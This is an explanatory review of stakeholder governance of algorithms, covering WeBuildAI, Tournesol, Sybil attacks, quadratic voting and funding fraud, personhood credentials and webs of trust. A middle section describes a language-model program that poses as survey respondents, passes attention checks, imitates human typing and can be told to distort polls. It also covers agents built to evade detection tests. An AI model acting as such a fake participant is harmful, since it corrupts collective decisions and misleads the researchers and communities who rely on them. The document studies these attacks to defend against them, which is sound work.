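# Aggregating stakeholder preferences in algorithmic governance: verification, trust, generalisation and secure aggregation

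## Letting stakeholders decide what an algorithm favours

In stakeholder governance of an algorithm, the people it affects decide, at least in part, what it favours. A video platform's algorithm puts some videos above others, and a food charity's algorithm sends a van-load of bread to one shelter rather than another. The algorithm's owner usually chooses the criteria. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes most consequential choices in AI development as the work of a few central decision-makers. The paper defines a *stakeholder* as anyone the system affects, which often means the public at large. A *participant* is an account that submits judgements about *entities*, such as videos, charities or policies.

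People can contribute to an AI system without governing it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems made of components from many different people, but it disclaims any collective governance because the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves. Governance in the stronger sense means that stakeholders' judgements go directly into the algorithm's decisions, without a designer who is free to ignore them.

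Letting stakeholders decide is worthwhile because, for many tasks, experts can't write down the right criteria. Nobody has a complete and widely accepted specification of a good video recommendation, for example. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) compares the problem to criminal punishment, where societies never agreed on the correct sentence for every crime and instead wrote constitutions that fix how the law may change. The equivalent for an algorithm is to specify who decides and by what procedure.

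### Why a poll or a like button is not enough

A poll can settle a broad principle, but *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) points out that people who fully share a principle still disagree about the objectives, thresholds and trade-offs that an algorithm needs in explicit form. For example, someone has to turn "help poorer neighbourhoods" into a number of extra minutes of driving. If a developer chooses that number after reading the poll, the developer is still deciding what the algorithm favours.

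A like button produces plenty of data about particular items, but the data are hard to interpret. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, object that a yes-or-no signal cannot express how widely a video should be recommended, which is a matter of degree. A five-point rating can express degrees, but viewers' standards differ, so very rigorous viewers may rate a mathematics video lower for reliability than easygoing viewers rate a much sloppier one. What people click on can also differ from what they would endorse on reflection, a distinction Hoang, Faucon and colleagues draw between preferences and *volitions*. Only users can press the button, but Hoang (2023), in the slides *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, counts non-users as stakeholders too. This is reasonable, since a person who never opens a platform still lives among people who get their health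 advice there.

### A fixed list of participants: WeBuildAI

The best-documented early attempt to do more than this is WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues built with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to recipients such as food pantries and shelters. Each dispatcher on staff chose recipients by hand, more than a hundred times on busy days, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest recipients tend to get less.

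Over a year, Lee and colleagues presented this trade-off to 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part. 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on the recipient organisations' staff to represent their interests.

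Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions. A question described two randomly generated recipients and asked which should get the donation. The descriptions covered eight factors: travel time, the organisation's size, food access, income and poverty in its neighbourhood, the time since its last donation, its recent total, and the type of food. From the answers the researchers fitted a vector of weights $\beta_i$ for each participant $i$, so that a recipient with features $x$ has a typical value of

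$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^\top x.$$

The model allows for inconsistent choices by adding a normally distributed error to each recipient's value and predicting that the participant picks the recipient with the higher total. If one recipient's value before error exceeds the other's by one standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, the participant should pick that recipient about 84% of the time.

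Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand, then chose between a model built from those rules and one learned from their comparisons of cases, labelled only X and Y. Ten chose the learned model. One shelter director kept his own rules, although they matched 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought policy should start from principles rather than cases. A staff member found that comparing cases had led her to emphasise travel time, while writing rules had led her to emphasise poverty and income. This is a problem for any system of this kind, because part of what it records as a person's preference depends on how the question was asked.

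WeBuildAI combines the models using the Borda rule. Each model ranks all $m$ possible recipients, and the recipient in position $k$ gets $m-k$ points. Suppose one model ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and a school third, while another ranks the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. The pantry gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, the shelter 1 + 2 = 3 and the school 0 + 1 = 1, so the shelter wins even though only one model ranked it first.

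All participants but one thought that influence should depend on role, so Lee and colleagues weighted the votes by averaging the participants' proposals. Staff of the organisation received 46% of the weight, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Split among three staff and six donors, these shares give one staff member about eight times the weight of one donor. Even the donors mostly put themselves last, reasoning that their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

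Participants generally thought the algorithm was fair, and several thought better of the organisation for consulting them. The exception was a volunteer who trusted the organisation less after seeing from the models that staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most (food access, income and poverty). She also wondered whether the others had put as much effort into their models as she had. She still trusted the algorithm, but was glad that a human made the final decision.

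The researchers reran 1,760 past donations through the finished algorithm. It distributed them more evenly than the human dispatchers had, scoring 42 on the Gini index of inequality against their 68, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all. It also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles against 6.15. These results are good, but the dispatchers were a weak baseline. Their uneven pattern came partly from remembering the same organisations repeatedly, and choosing recipients at random was more even than either, with a score of 32. The test was also a simulation, and field deployment was still to come.

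A deeper complaint is that participants could choose only between the options they were given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools as its case and argues that participation through individual preferences may hold back social justice, because it leaves too little room for other forms of democratic expression. For example, a parent who ranks five schools has no way to ask for a better sixth one. Bachmann and colleagues likewise put first the decision whether to build a system at all. The methods that follow do not answer this objection, because they concern how to score a set of entities once people have agreed that a system should score them.

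*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to a public website to build a model that picks the least bad outcome when a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), 289 online workers compared eight patient profiles. The algorithm used the resulting weights only to break ties between plans with the maximum number of transplants. This was a proof of concept that would need doctors, patients and policy-makers before any real use.

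### When anyone may join

In all these systems, the list of participants is complete before the algorithm makes its first decision. The WeBuildAI organisers knew everyone on the list and which group each person belonged to, so they could interview a participant whose answers looked odd and set a weight for each group.

A fixed list also excludes some people, such as 412 Food Rescue's clients, and Lee and colleagues hoped to try an open version that people could join at any time. But an open system loses most of what made WeBuildAI manageable. The organiser no longer knows how many people are behind the accounts. Newcomers each choose a handful of entities to judge, so two participants may have none in common. Once the result matters to someone with money or a cause, the system will also attract attackers. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of some 6 billion fake accounts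 in one year.

Tournesol, an open platform that a Swiss association runs, is an attempt to work under these conditions. Participants pick two YouTube videos and indicate on a slider which one the platform should recommend more widely, and by how much. Since September 2023 its scores have come from an open-source pipeline that Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) present in *Solidago*. The pipeline has six stages:

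1. Trust: the pipeline gives every account a trust score from 0 to 1, starting from *pretrusted* users (on Tournesol, people with an email address at a vetted institution) and spreading outwards through *vouches*, in which one participant states that another account belongs to a real person with no other account.
2. Voting rights: it converts trust scores into the weight that each account carries on each entity, leaving some weight for accounts that nobody has vouched for.
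3. Preference learning: it turns each participant's comparisons into that participant's own scores for the entities compared.
4. Scaling: it adjusts those scores so that a harsh judge's numbers and a generous judge's numbers mean the same thing.
5. Aggregation: it combines the adjusted scores into one score per entity, with a limit on how far any given amount of voting right can move the result.
6. Display: it squeezes the final scores into a readable range between −100 and 100.

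WeBuildAI has counterparts to the preference learning and aggregation stages. The trust and voting rights stages exist because participation is open, and scaling matters far more when participants judge different things.

### The participants a design must handle

Most participants in such a system answer honestly but inconsistently. One WeBuildAI volunteer favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, until writing a rule led her to decide that size should not matter. The learned models' agreement with participants' new answers ranged from 56%, barely better than chance, to 94%. Such inconsistency is the mildest problem, because independent errors tend to cancel out as the number of participants grows.

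Collecting more reviews does not remove a bias that the reviewers share. Hoang jokes that Parisian reviewers complain about everything and Marseillais reviewers exaggerate everything, so a video reviewed mostly by Parisians will look worse than it is. Among Tournesol's early contributors, one kept the slider close to the middle while another, judging similar videos, pushed it towards the ends. Bias can also come from who joins. The platform's founders expected young, technology-minded men to be over-represented, and adding a thousand more of them would not make the sample more like the public.

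Real people with one account each may also act strategically, misreporting what they want in order to get more of it. Lee and colleagues thought this unlikely in WeBuildAI, because a model feeds into many unpredictable decisions and nobody can foresee what a lie would gain. That reasoning seems too optimistic when a whole group shares an interest. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a majority and a minority that each report one vector of weights, which the system averages in proportion to the groups' sizes. Each group wants to win as many decisions as possible overall, so it doesn't need to foresee any single one.

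Averaging the two groups' vectors gives the minority less than its proportional share of disputed cases, even when both groups report honestly. If a 30% minority's vector is at 90° to the majority's, the average lies about 23° from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 23/90 of the disputed cases, or roughly 26%. If the vectors are 150° apart, its share falls to about 13%. When both groups report strategically, there may be no stable outcome, and if there is one, the majority wins every dispute. WeBuildAI uses a different mechanism, the Borda rule, but Feffer and colleagues note that switching to Borda does not necessarily prevent strategic voting.

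A hacked account is harder to spot than a strategic one, because it belongs to a real person with a genuine record and has already passed the system's entry checks. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues stress that a fixed list of participants does not protect against hacked accounts or against malicious people on the list. A design can do little more in advance than limit the damage any one account can cause.

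A person or group can get around that limit with a *Sybil attack*, which uses many fake accounts that appear to belong to different people. The direct remedy is *proof of personhood*, evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. In 2021, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues saw no reliable way to provide it at scale.

### A broadcaster and an attacker

We use one example for every stage of the problem. A public broadcaster lets residents rank its videos by comparing them in pairs, and its site promotes the videos that score highest. An attacker wants to push a documentary down the ranking. He holds one account that a genuine resident has vouched for and a thousand others with no vouches or history.

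Suppose fifty residents give the documentary +1 and all 1,001 of the attacker's accounts give it −1. A plain average is (50 − 1001)/1051, or about −0.90, and the documentary is no longer shown. If the broadcaster ignores every account without a vouch, the average rises to (50 − 1)/51, or about 0.96. But this rule also excludes any honest resident who has just signed up and knows nobody on the site, and the attacker can get round it by using his one vouched account to vouch for the other thousand.

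Suppose the broadcaster stops that as well. Most of its catalogue is obscure, and many videos have no judgements at all. If the attacker uses their single account to score one of those videos, both the average and the median will equal the attacker's score.

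## Verifying that each participant is one real person

The broadcaster could throw out the attacker's thousand extra accounts if it knew that one man ran them all. To "verify" an account can mean establishing any of four facts about it:

- Human: a person operates the account, rather than a program.
- Unique: that person has no other account on the site.
- Eligible: the person belongs to the group entitled to take part, such as the region's residents.
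- Identified: the site knows who the person is.

An account can pass one of these checks and fail another. Someone who solves a picture puzzle for each of a thousand accounts shows that a human is behind every account, but not that each belongs to a different person. A tourist with one account is human and unique but ineligible. A passport identifies its holder, but someone with two nationalities could register twice if the site compares only passport numbers. Conversely, a clerk can stop people voting twice by marking each voter's finger with ink, without learning anyone's name.

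Proof of personhood shows that a participant is human and unique. Uniqueness is harder to prove, and a consultation that doesn't check it can be flooded with fake comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, its rules against internet providers favouring some traffic. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots generated nearly 18 million of the comments.

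### What a network cannot establish by itself

In *The Sybil Attack*, the classic argument about uniqueness, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two names belong to two participants or to one.

A computer can observe the messages it receives, each carrying a cryptographic signature that only the key's holder can produce. Messages signed with the same key therefore come from the same sender, but two different keys may also belong to one person, because anyone can make another key.

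Evidence that participants are different people can come from a trusted authority, from the computer's own tests, or from other participants. Without an authority, a test has to require something that two people could do but one could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in a minute. It must also be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times. If the broadcaster set a puzzle that a ten-year-old phone could solve, an attacker with the computing power of a thousand such phones could pass as a thousand people.

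Everyone also has to take the test at the same moment. If the broadcaster tests accounts as they sign up, the attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzle for one account on Monday and another on Tuesday, and so open any number of accounts. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the broadcaster can keep asking to see data that it told each account to store, but a test that fills most of a participant's disk leaves little room for anything else.

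The remaining option is to have participants vouch for each other. Suppose the computer accepts any identity that $q$ already accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who gets $q$ identities of his own accepted can then use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can get many identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 900 honest participants and three vouches required, he can present a different identity to each of 300 groups of three, and all 300 identities will be accepted.

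Without an authority, a system can verify that its participants are distinct only if they have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are failures in the whole system. Douceur judged these conditions unrealistic at large scale, and that is hard to dispute for a public website.

Douceur's argument shows that a guarantee requires an authority, but not that any authority will do the job well. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half the literature either recommended trusted certification or offered no solution, and it notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. The argument also does not rule out limiting the harm that fake accounts do. It considers only the resources of machines, whereas every person has exactly one body, which matters for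 the in-person methods below.

### How much an extra account is worth

The harm also depends on the rule that turns accounts into influence. Under *quadratic voting*, a voter who commits a budget $B$ gets $\sqrt{B}$ votes, so that people can express strong feelings without the rich dominating. Someone who splits the budget equally over $k$ accounts gets

$$k\sqrt{B/k} = \sqrt{kB}$$

votes, a gain of $\sqrt{k}$. Here is what 10,000 tokens buy under three rules:

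| Rule | One account with 10,000 tokens | 100 accounts with 100 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 10,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
| Quadratic voting | 100 votes | 1,000 votes |
| One vote per account | 1 vote | 100 votes |

When each token carries one vote, a person gains nothing by splitting their tokens across several identities, but this rule gives power to whoever has the most money. Rules that treat people more equally are more vulnerable to fake identities.

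The problem is acute in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens and can open as many wallets as they like. Some supporters of quadratic voting hoped that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, proved otherwise. If every wallet costs $c$ tokens in fees, an attacker with $n$ wallets gets

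$$n\sqrt{B/n - c}$$

votes. The best choice leaves exactly $c$ tokens in each wallet, which means spending half the budget on fees and getting $B/(2\sqrt{c})$ votes. With 10,000 tokens and a fee of one token, the attacker opens 5,000 wallets and gets 5,000 votes instead of 100. Quadrupling the fee only halves his votes. More importantly, doubling his budget always doubles them, so the square root restrains honest holders who keep one wallet and no longer restrains him.

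Bennett and colleagues then replayed fifty past proposals from five DAOs. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, matching all the votes cast would cost about $303 million on average under one vote per token, but about $75,000 under quadratic voting if the money were spread over many wallets. The same $75,000 in a single wallet would provide 1/259 of the votes needed. These figures come from simulating a rule change, and a visible attack might bring out more honest voters, but it would take a great many of them to close a gap that large.

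Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, has dealt with the problem using real money. It tops up small donations from a pool by *quadratic funding*, in which a project that receives donations $c_1, c_2, \dots$ is due

$$\left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots\right)^2.$$

Under the formula, a single gift of $100 earns no subsidy, but gifts of $1 from a hundred people become $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. Gitcoin fits the subsidies into a fixed pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000 according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), but a donor who pretends to be a hundred people still takes a much larger share of it. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), the paper that proposed the formula, named fraud and collusion as its central weaknesses. It recommended identity checks and audits of small groups that attract large subsidies,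 with fines well above the sum stolen to make up for undetected fraud.

Gitcoin estimated that the share of fake donors rose from 6.4% in its eleventh round to 22.1% in its fourteenth. Its *GR14 Governance Brief* describes how, in the later round, human reviewers judged a sample of accounts and a statistical model trained on such judgements scored the rest. The process flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors and cancelled their effect on the pool. Yet Gitcoin estimated from the reviews that only about 9,900 donors were fake, or 11,200 at the top of the margin of error. Even on the higher figure, the process wrongly flagged some 4,800 people.

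Gitcoin attributed much of this to cutting the number of human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000 in a round where it estimated that the flags protected $879,000 of matching money. In two earlier rounds, the process had erred in the other direction, flagging fewer accounts than the reviews implied were fake. The reviewers' judgements are educated guesses, so nobody knows the true number. Many of the fake donors gave from several accounts because they hoped a project would later hand out free tokens to each of its donors, not because they wanted the matching money.

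The same team used an invented example to argue for detecting fake accounts after entry instead of imposing strict entry checks. In the example, 20 of 100 accounts are fake. Strict checks leave 20 accounts with full influence and 20 with partial influence, because most people can't or won't complete them. Detection admits everyone and then removes 15 accounts, two of them genuine, which leaves 78 of the 80 real people and 7 fakes. The team worked on detection and chose the numbers, but the example does show that a check can keep out fakes and still make the result less representative.

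Later rounds combined entry checks with detection. *Gitcoin Grants Rounds* records that in 2024 a model examined each donor's transaction history and the matching formula took account of clusters of donors. By late 2025, according to Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, donors needed a high enough score from that model, or enough "stamps" (pieces of evidence about the account), for their gifts to attract matching money. Human Passport, the company behind the scores, acknowledges that wallets with little history may not have counted towards matching in an earlier round, though the projects still received the gifts.

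Checking that each participant is one real person would not stop real people from cooperating. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a programme run by the blockchain network Optimism, where voters cannot split their tokens over many wallets. Suppose that spending $x$ on a project gives it $\sqrt{x}$ votes, and that two voters with a budget of $T$ each care about different projects. If each voter spends everything on their own project, each project gets $\sqrt{T}$ votes. If both split their budgets equally between the projects, each project gets $2\sqrt{T/2} = \sqrt{2T}$. With $n$ voters and $n$ projects, cooperation multiplies each project's votes by $\sqrt{n}$, the same factor one voter would gain by splitting a budget over $n$ accounts.

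### Fake participants run by language models

Gitcoin's reviewers looked for accounts that behaved like fakes. Online surveys also depend on detecting fake participants by their behaviour, and they have become the main setting for testing whether language models can evade this detection.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes a program he built that completes surveys by itself. The program extracts each question from the web page and passes it to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model answers as an invented person with a given age, income, education and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers. The program then imitates human reading times and mouse movements and types the answers key by key, with typos.

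It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are trap questions meant to catch careless respondents. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. Its personas were also coherent. For example, an 88-year-old grandmother reported spending no time at children's sports events because her children had grown up. Personas without a high-school education named 30% of US state capitals, compared with 95.5% for those with postgraduate degrees.

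One operator can run any number of these personas and give them all the same political instruction. Westwood showed that the program could follow instructions to distort a poll. The accounts don't need to contact each other, so a site that looks for suspicious accounts by checking who follows or messages whom would not find them.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, dispute that surveys are in such danger. They argue that completing one survey is much easier than going undetected for months on a managed platform that tracks devices and compares each account's behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Still, the distinction between completing one survey and lasting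 on a platform is sound, so measurements on actual platforms were needed.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey, with twelve tests for AI, to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to participants from seven online platforms. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of the real people failed them. Five worked well, including one that analysed typing rhythm and one that hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms the figure ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text.

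Agents whose designers hadn't seen the tests failed every time. One designer had full knowledge of the survey and could practise on it, and the four tests his agent tried to evade never caught it. Zhang and colleagues find this only mildly worrying, because the agent cost $6.23 per survey and a participant earned $1. That is reasonable for surveys, since most people who cheat on them do it for the money.

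It is much less reassuring for a system that governs something. At the same price, a thousand fake residents would cost the broadcaster's attacker $6,230, a small sum for burying a documentary that threatens his business. He could also create the accounts months in advance and give them a believable history. A platform that publishes its code, as Tournesol does, gives attackers much of the knowledge that made the difference in the experiment. Behavioural tests can raise the price of a fake account, but they are a weak basis for deciding who gets a vote.

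Tests of being human also do nothing about cheating by humans, since paid workers with ten accounts each would pass every one. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, considers coordinated human fraud part of the same broader problem.

### Email addresses and official identity

The remaining methods get their evidence from outside the site. The cheapest is the email check that gives Tournesol its pretrusted users. The organisers manually maintain a list of trusted email domains (the part of an address after the @). Hoang and colleagues include a domain if it seems unlikely that anyone could create many fake accounts from it. The list includes the domains of the Swiss university EPFL and the World Health Organization. It excludes Gmail, because anyone can open an account there, and personal domains, because their owners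 can create as many addresses as they like.

This takes the participant a minute and requires almost nothing from the platform. In Douceur's terms, the platform relies on an implicit authority, the office that issues addresses at EPFL. That office never agreed to guarantee one address per person. If it began letting staff create extra addresses, Tournesol's protection would weaken without any change at Tournesol. A hacker who broke into the university's mail server could also create many trusted addresses.

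The larger drawback is that the rule excludes most potential contributors, as Hoang and colleagues concede, and those it admits tend to work or study at a certain kind of institution. Tournesol therefore lets participants vouch for others, which brings back the difficulties that Douceur described.

Many more people have a phone number. X requires a unique number from each contributor to Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts. But virtual numbers are easy to obtain, and Adler and colleagues conclude that neither phone numbers nor email addresses are scarce enough to show that two users are different people. They cite an estimate that the underground market in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128 million a year in 2022.

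Government identity is stronger, because the state has usually met the person or examined other documents. Unlike email, it can also establish eligibility, since an official address would show that someone lives in the broadcaster's region. But checking a document remotely is unreliable. Many sites ask for a selfie with a driving licence, which AI tools can now fake convincingly. Fraudsters can also buy photographs of real people holding up their passports.

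Official records exclude people too, since around 850 million people have no official identity document. Even where records are good, matching people against them can go wrong. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of removing fraudulent respondents from surveys, and found that checking names against a voter register made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents. Identity checks also create a privacy risk for a site that collects opinions. If the broadcaster keeps passport details next to each resident's judgements, a hacker or a future government could learn who wanted which documentary promoted.

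The European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that stores official credentials, may reduce that cost. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer one to its citizens and residents by the end of 2026. The holder can reveal one fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of the document, so the wallet is well suited to proving eligibility. Proving uniqueness requires more, because if a wallet can present a fresh pseudonym to the same site each time, the site cannot distinguish one returning resident from two residents.

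### Bodies as proof

A biometric system compares people's physical features to check that no one enrols twice. The best-known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which photographs a person's irises with a device called the Orb. Software turns the image into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person receives a credential. World doesn't require a passport, so people without documents can enrol if they can reach an Orb. By the company's count, about 12 million people had enrolled by spring 2025.

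Uniqueness checks become harder as a biometric system grows, because each newcomer must differ from everyone already enrolled. Suppose comparing two strangers' irises produces a false match once in a billion times. With 10 million people enrolled, about 1% of honest newcomers would match somebody by chance, and the system would turn them away unless it had another way to check whether they had already enrolled.

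Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects and keeps data. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. Bavaria's authority ordered it that December to provide for the deletion of iris data in line with European law. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court told it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, partly because it had offered people cryptocurrency in exchange for their consent. Adler and colleagues note that governments lifted some of the earlier restrictions.

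A system that uses biometrics to stop people enrolling twice cannot delete all of a person's biometric data and still recognise them if they return. If World erased every trace of a person's iris, that person could enrol again as somebody new. Storing iris codes in a form that no single party can read alone might reduce this conflict, but the system would still hold data that depends on the person's body.

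In-person events avoid the database. Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed *pseudonym parties* in 2008, and Maria Borge, Ford and colleagues developed them into a proof-of-personhood system in 2017. People gather at an agreed place, and the organisers close the doors at a set time. As each person leaves, an organiser registers one cryptographic key for them without requiring a name. If there are several venues, they must all close their doors at the same time so that nobody can attend two.

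The design meets conditions that Douceur thought unrealistic for computers, because everyone has the same resource (one body) and takes the test at the same time. Afterwards, a participant can prove to a website that their key is on the published list without revealing which key is theirs. The proof includes a tag that stays the same whenever that person visits that site, so the site can detect a second registration.

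The main drawback is that people must attend in person, which is harder for those who are ill, work shifts, care for small children or live far from a venue. Events also have to be repeated so that newcomers can join. Corrupt organisers could register keys for people who were never there, so independent observers have to count the attendees. Such events are more practical for the broadcaster, which serves one region and could hold them in its town halls, than for a worldwide video platform.

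### Credentials that prove personhood and nothing else

Adler and colleagues generalise these methods into a *personhood credential*. It can be based on a tax number, an iris scan or attendance at an event, provided that the issuer gives each person at most one and that nobody can trace how the holder uses it.

Here is one way such a credential can work. When a resident enrols, her phone generates a secret number $s$, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. When she joins the broadcaster's site, her phone combines the secret with the site's name to compute a pseudonym,

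$$P = H(s, \text{site}),$$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that $P$ comes from a secret bearing the issuer's signature, which reveals neither the secret nor the signature. If she tries to register again, her phone must produce the same $P$, and the site will refuse. On another site she has a different pseudonym, and the two sites cannot link them even if they cooperate with the issuer.

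The broadcaster learns that she is human and has no other account based on that credential. If she breaks the rules, it can ban her pseudonym, and she can't return under another. To check that she is a resident, it would need a second credential proving where she lives.

A limit of one credential per issuer is weaker than a limit of one per person. Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person online. But if the broadcaster accepts three issuers, someone with all three credentials can open three accounts, while a neighbour with one credential can open only one. Adler and colleagues accept this because three is a small, known number, and the extra accounts hardly matter for limiting spam. They matter more for voting, because the extra votes go to people with the time and documents to enrol with every issuer. A platform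 could accept a single issuer instead, but that would give the issuer the power Adler and colleagues wanted to avoid.

An issuer can also cheat by secretly creating credentials for itself; 10,000 credentials would give it 10,000 votes. This is hard to detect from outside because the system's privacy prevents a site that notices a suspicious group of accounts from tracing them back to their enrolment. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits. They also warn that a hostile government could suppress dissent by denying credentials to its critics, or by keeping the necessary hardware out of the country.

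### Rented credentials and delegated votes

Now suppose the broadcaster requires a perfect personhood credential. The attacker has one account, and fifty honest residents give the documentary +1. He pays fifty people who never use the site €20 each, €1,000 in total, to register with their own credentials and give him their passwords. He then votes −1 from all 51 accounts, which brings the average score to (50 − 51)/101, just below zero.

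Proof of personhood shows that a distinct person enrolled for each account, but not who makes the judgements afterwards. For example, one man who controls 51 accounts is carrying out a Sybil attack, even if every credential is genuine and belongs to a different person.

A personhood check forces the attacker to find a new person for each account, which is a large improvement on letting him create accounts for free. The price of an attack then depends on turnout. Against 5,000 honest voters, he would need to rent about 5,000 accounts, which would cost €100,000 at €20 each, and he would probably struggle to keep so many sellers quiet. Bennett and colleagues similarly conclude that personhood checks protect a DAO vote only if the credentials cost more than the attacker stands to win. When a vote controls millions of dollars, they expect attackers to find sellers.

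Credentials that expire, or that require the holder to confirm their identity regularly, make renting them out less convenient. Adler and colleagues include such a check in their definition. It won't stop a seller who will confirm whenever the buyer asks, or one who keeps the account and votes as instructed. The second case is ordinary vote buying, which calls for secret ballots.

A resident who lets an AI agent vote for her is a different case, because no outsider has taken control. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, discuss survey participants who let agents answer for them to earn a few dollars with less work. These participants mean no harm, but an agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used. Similarly, an agent might compare two documentaries about a town's hospital without knowing what it's like to wait there.

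Adler and colleagues see legitimate uses for AI agents, and a credential can show that an agent acts for a real person. It can also show that ten agents have the same owner, so that they get one vote between them. A site could ban delegation instead, but it would struggle to enforce the ban on someone who signs up in person and then lets an agent take over.

If a resident tells her agent that she wants more local history and less celebrity news, and it applies this to videos she doesn't have time to watch, its votes still express her view, though less exactly than her own comparisons would. If she tells it nothing, its votes reflect whatever the model tends to choose. A thousand residents who did that with the same model would cast a thousand valid votes that reflect roughly one opinion, and the company that trains the model could change them all with an update. Proof of personhood cannot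 detect this, because each of the thousand is a different person. The broadcaster could ask residents to confirm a sample of their agents' choices, which would at least reveal agents whose choices their owners disagree with.

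## Webs of trust and their limits

Vouching can admit genuine people who have no vetted email address, cannot reach an event or would rather not show a passport. The broadcaster's site pretrusts Ana because she has an email address at the local university. She vouches for Ben, who has no such address, and Ben vouches for Carl. Carl is the attacker, and Ben's vouch gives him the one vouched account he starts with.

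### What a vouch asserts

Ben can confirm that Carl is a real person by meeting him, but in vouching for him, Ben also states that Carl has no other account, which Ben can hardly check. If someone at a tennis club knows the same man as Charlie and vouches for a second account, Carl gets two votes even though both vouchers honestly reported what they knew.

If Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carl, it doesn't follow that Ana should trust Carl. Ana knows that Ben is genuine, but she may not know whether he checks anything before he vouches. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008), in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, separate trust from trustworthiness, and Ben can easily trust someone who doesn't deserve it. A *trust metric* is an algorithm that decides from a network of vouches which accounts to accept. Levien (2002), in *Attack resistant trust metrics*, notes that some metrics let people mark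 an account as trustworthy without trusting it to vouch for others.

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, makes a similar distinction. Its users need to know whether a published key belongs to the person named on it. Instead of relying on a central authority, they sign the keys of people whose identity they have checked, which creates a *web of trust*. Each user also records how far they trust each key's owner to check other people. By default, GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, accepts a key if one fully trusted owner or three partly trusted owners have signed it and the chain of signatures is at most five steps long.

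Limiting the length of a chain makes sense because errors accumulate. If five people vouch in a chain and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time. PGP is of limited help to the broadcaster, though, because each user decides whose keys to accept, whereas a public vote needs one list for everyone. PGP also doesn't stop a person from having several keys.

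### Advogato and the flow of trust

The simplest way to get one list is to accept every account linked to a pretrusted account by a chain of vouches. A single careless vouch then lets an attacker add any number of fake accounts.

Requiring several vouches per account doesn't solve this because, as Douceur pointed out, the first few fakes accepted can vouch for the rest. If each account needs three vouches, an attacker has to trick people only about nine times to get three fakes accepted. If he instead takes over three accepted accounts, a metric that evaluates each account separately will accept any number of fakes they vouch for.

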